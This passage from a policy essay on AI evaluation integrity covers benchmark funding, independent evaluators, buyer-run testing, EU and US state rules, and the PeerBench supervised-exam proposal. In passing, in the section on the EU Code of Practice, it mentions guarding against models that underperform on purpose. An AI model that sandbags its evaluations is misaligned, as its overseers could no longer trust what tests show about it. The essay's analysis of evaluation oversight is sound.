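A benchmark maker that captured all the value would spend $100 million, which is also the best amount for society, but one that captures 30% spends only $9 million. Esposito and Zhang expect good tests to cost more as models improve, since few experts can write questions hard enough to tell the best models apart. Their evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts, but the case for public money does not depend on it. They also want independent governance, so that whoever pays does not control the questions.

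### Public institutes and independent evaluators

At a workshop on having outsiders do more AI evaluation, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports her remark.

Nine countries and the EU cooperate on evaluation methods through a network of public institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, a guide for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute separately recommended that evaluators clearly state a test's purpose and method but withhold details that could help someone do harm or contaminate later tests.

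Organisations that use AI evaluation scores seem to have made no public declaration like DORA. The network's guidance comes closest, but it is for people who run tests, whereas DORA's main recommendation is for people who use the results. A declaration might still help where users belong to organisations, such as newspapers and public purchasing offices. It would need checks from the start, since nobody has clearly measured DORA's effect and few of its signatories had posted the public statements it requested.

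Outside evaluators usually need a developer's cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, supports independent assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members largely free to decide when to allow them. Evaluators can also become dependent on the developers that fund them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator relies on a single client. But the Forum would help to start the fund, so an independent board would have to choose the evaluators to prevent the Forum's members from collectively picking their own.

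Whether an evaluator can enforce better practice depends on whether it can publish an unfavourable result without the developer's permission. METR could not be sure of that in October, because Anthropic had a right of veto, which it did not use.

### Large buyers

A large customer can reject a supplier's evidence without waiting for anyone else to sign a declaration. For example, a bank can test models on its own past cases, which no developer has seen, and require in the contract that the supplier deliver the version the bank tested. If the model performs worse than agreed, the bank can withhold payment.

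The US government has adopted part of this approach. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, with tests that reflect the expected use. An agency is supposed to stop using a system that does not meet the requirements, though its chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The rule would be most effective if agencies published the waivers and rejected products that failed.

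Small buyers cannot afford much testing, so they have more reason to rely on public rankings. A group of schools or clinics could share the cost of a private test, but its members would have to keep the questions secret for years.

### What the laws require

Laws can bind a developer that ignores conferences and leaderboards. But the laws now in force or about to take effect mainly concern severe risks, so they do little to restrict a company that advertises its best coding score.

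The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Their requirements differ:

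| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Rigorous tests for systemic risks, and tests by independent evaluators, with exceptions | The choice of tests and evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | The tests, the risk thresholds and whether to use outside evaluators |
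| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Much of the framework's content, including the tests |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A published safety framework and, from 2028, an annual independent audit | Much of the content of the framework |

The EU code comes closest to regulating the quality of a test. Its signatories agree to look for abilities that a weak test would miss and to guard against models that underperform on purpose. They can skip outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code describes evaluators' access only in general terms, so a developer could give them too little time to learn much and still satisfy the wording. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and under the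 Act's timetable the European Commission could impose them from August 2026.

SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because developers can be punished for breaking their promises, they also have a reason to promise less. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For a company above the $500 million revenue threshold used in both states, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

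Illinois's audit requirement is the first in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its value will depend on what auditors check. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company that ran a poor test exactly as promised will pass. A stricter audit would repeat some of the tests and examine the results the company left out. For all four rules, enforcement would mean a regulator or auditor rejecting an evaluation because it was inadequate, not just because it was late or missing.

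### Supervised tests and reporting standards

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, want AI evaluation to work more like a supervised school examination. In their design, PeerBench, each round lasts about a month, and developers must register their models before examiners write the secret questions. The examiners publish hashes of the questions and run the models. They reveal a random sample of questions for other examiners to check, publish the rest when the round ends, and never reuse any. Each examiner pays a deposit and can lose it for misconduct.

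Registration would change the incentives in the two-developer example, because a developer could not withhold a bad score after seeing it. The developer could still use other tests to choose among 30 versions before registering one, but luck on those tests would not raise its score on fresh questions. To benefit from luck on the fresh questions, it would have to register all 30 versions, and readers would see the other 29 scores.

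The random sample helps other examiners check for bias. If an examiner slips ten questions that favour a particular model into a set of 200, and reveals 40 at random, there is about a 90% chance that the 40 include at least one of the ten. The other examiners would still have to recognise the bias.

PeerBench has its own weaknesses. Wohnig and colleagues call for a sealed test environment, but in their prototype the examiners send questions to models through connections that the developers provide. A developer could therefore see the questions during the round or substitute a different model. Examiners also gain influence when their reviews match the final verdict, which rewards agreeing with the majority. Wohnig and colleagues leave several problems to future work, including how to combine scores from very different tests and how to reuse good questions. Reuse matters because writing a new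 set every month would be expensive, especially if Esposito and Zhang are right about the supply of experts.

A reporting standard such as Gringras and Salahshoor's checklist would be cheaper. But unless it also required developers to register tests in advance, a developer could still run 30 tests and report only one, in full detail.

Both proposals also need someone to make developers take part. A company that expects a poor result can decline to join PeerBench, just as it can leave a benchmark out of its technical report. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that an existing neutral body, such as the US standards agency NIST, could run the examination, but a neutral host cannot compel developers to take it. A large buyer could pressure them to do so by refusing to consider models without a supervised score.
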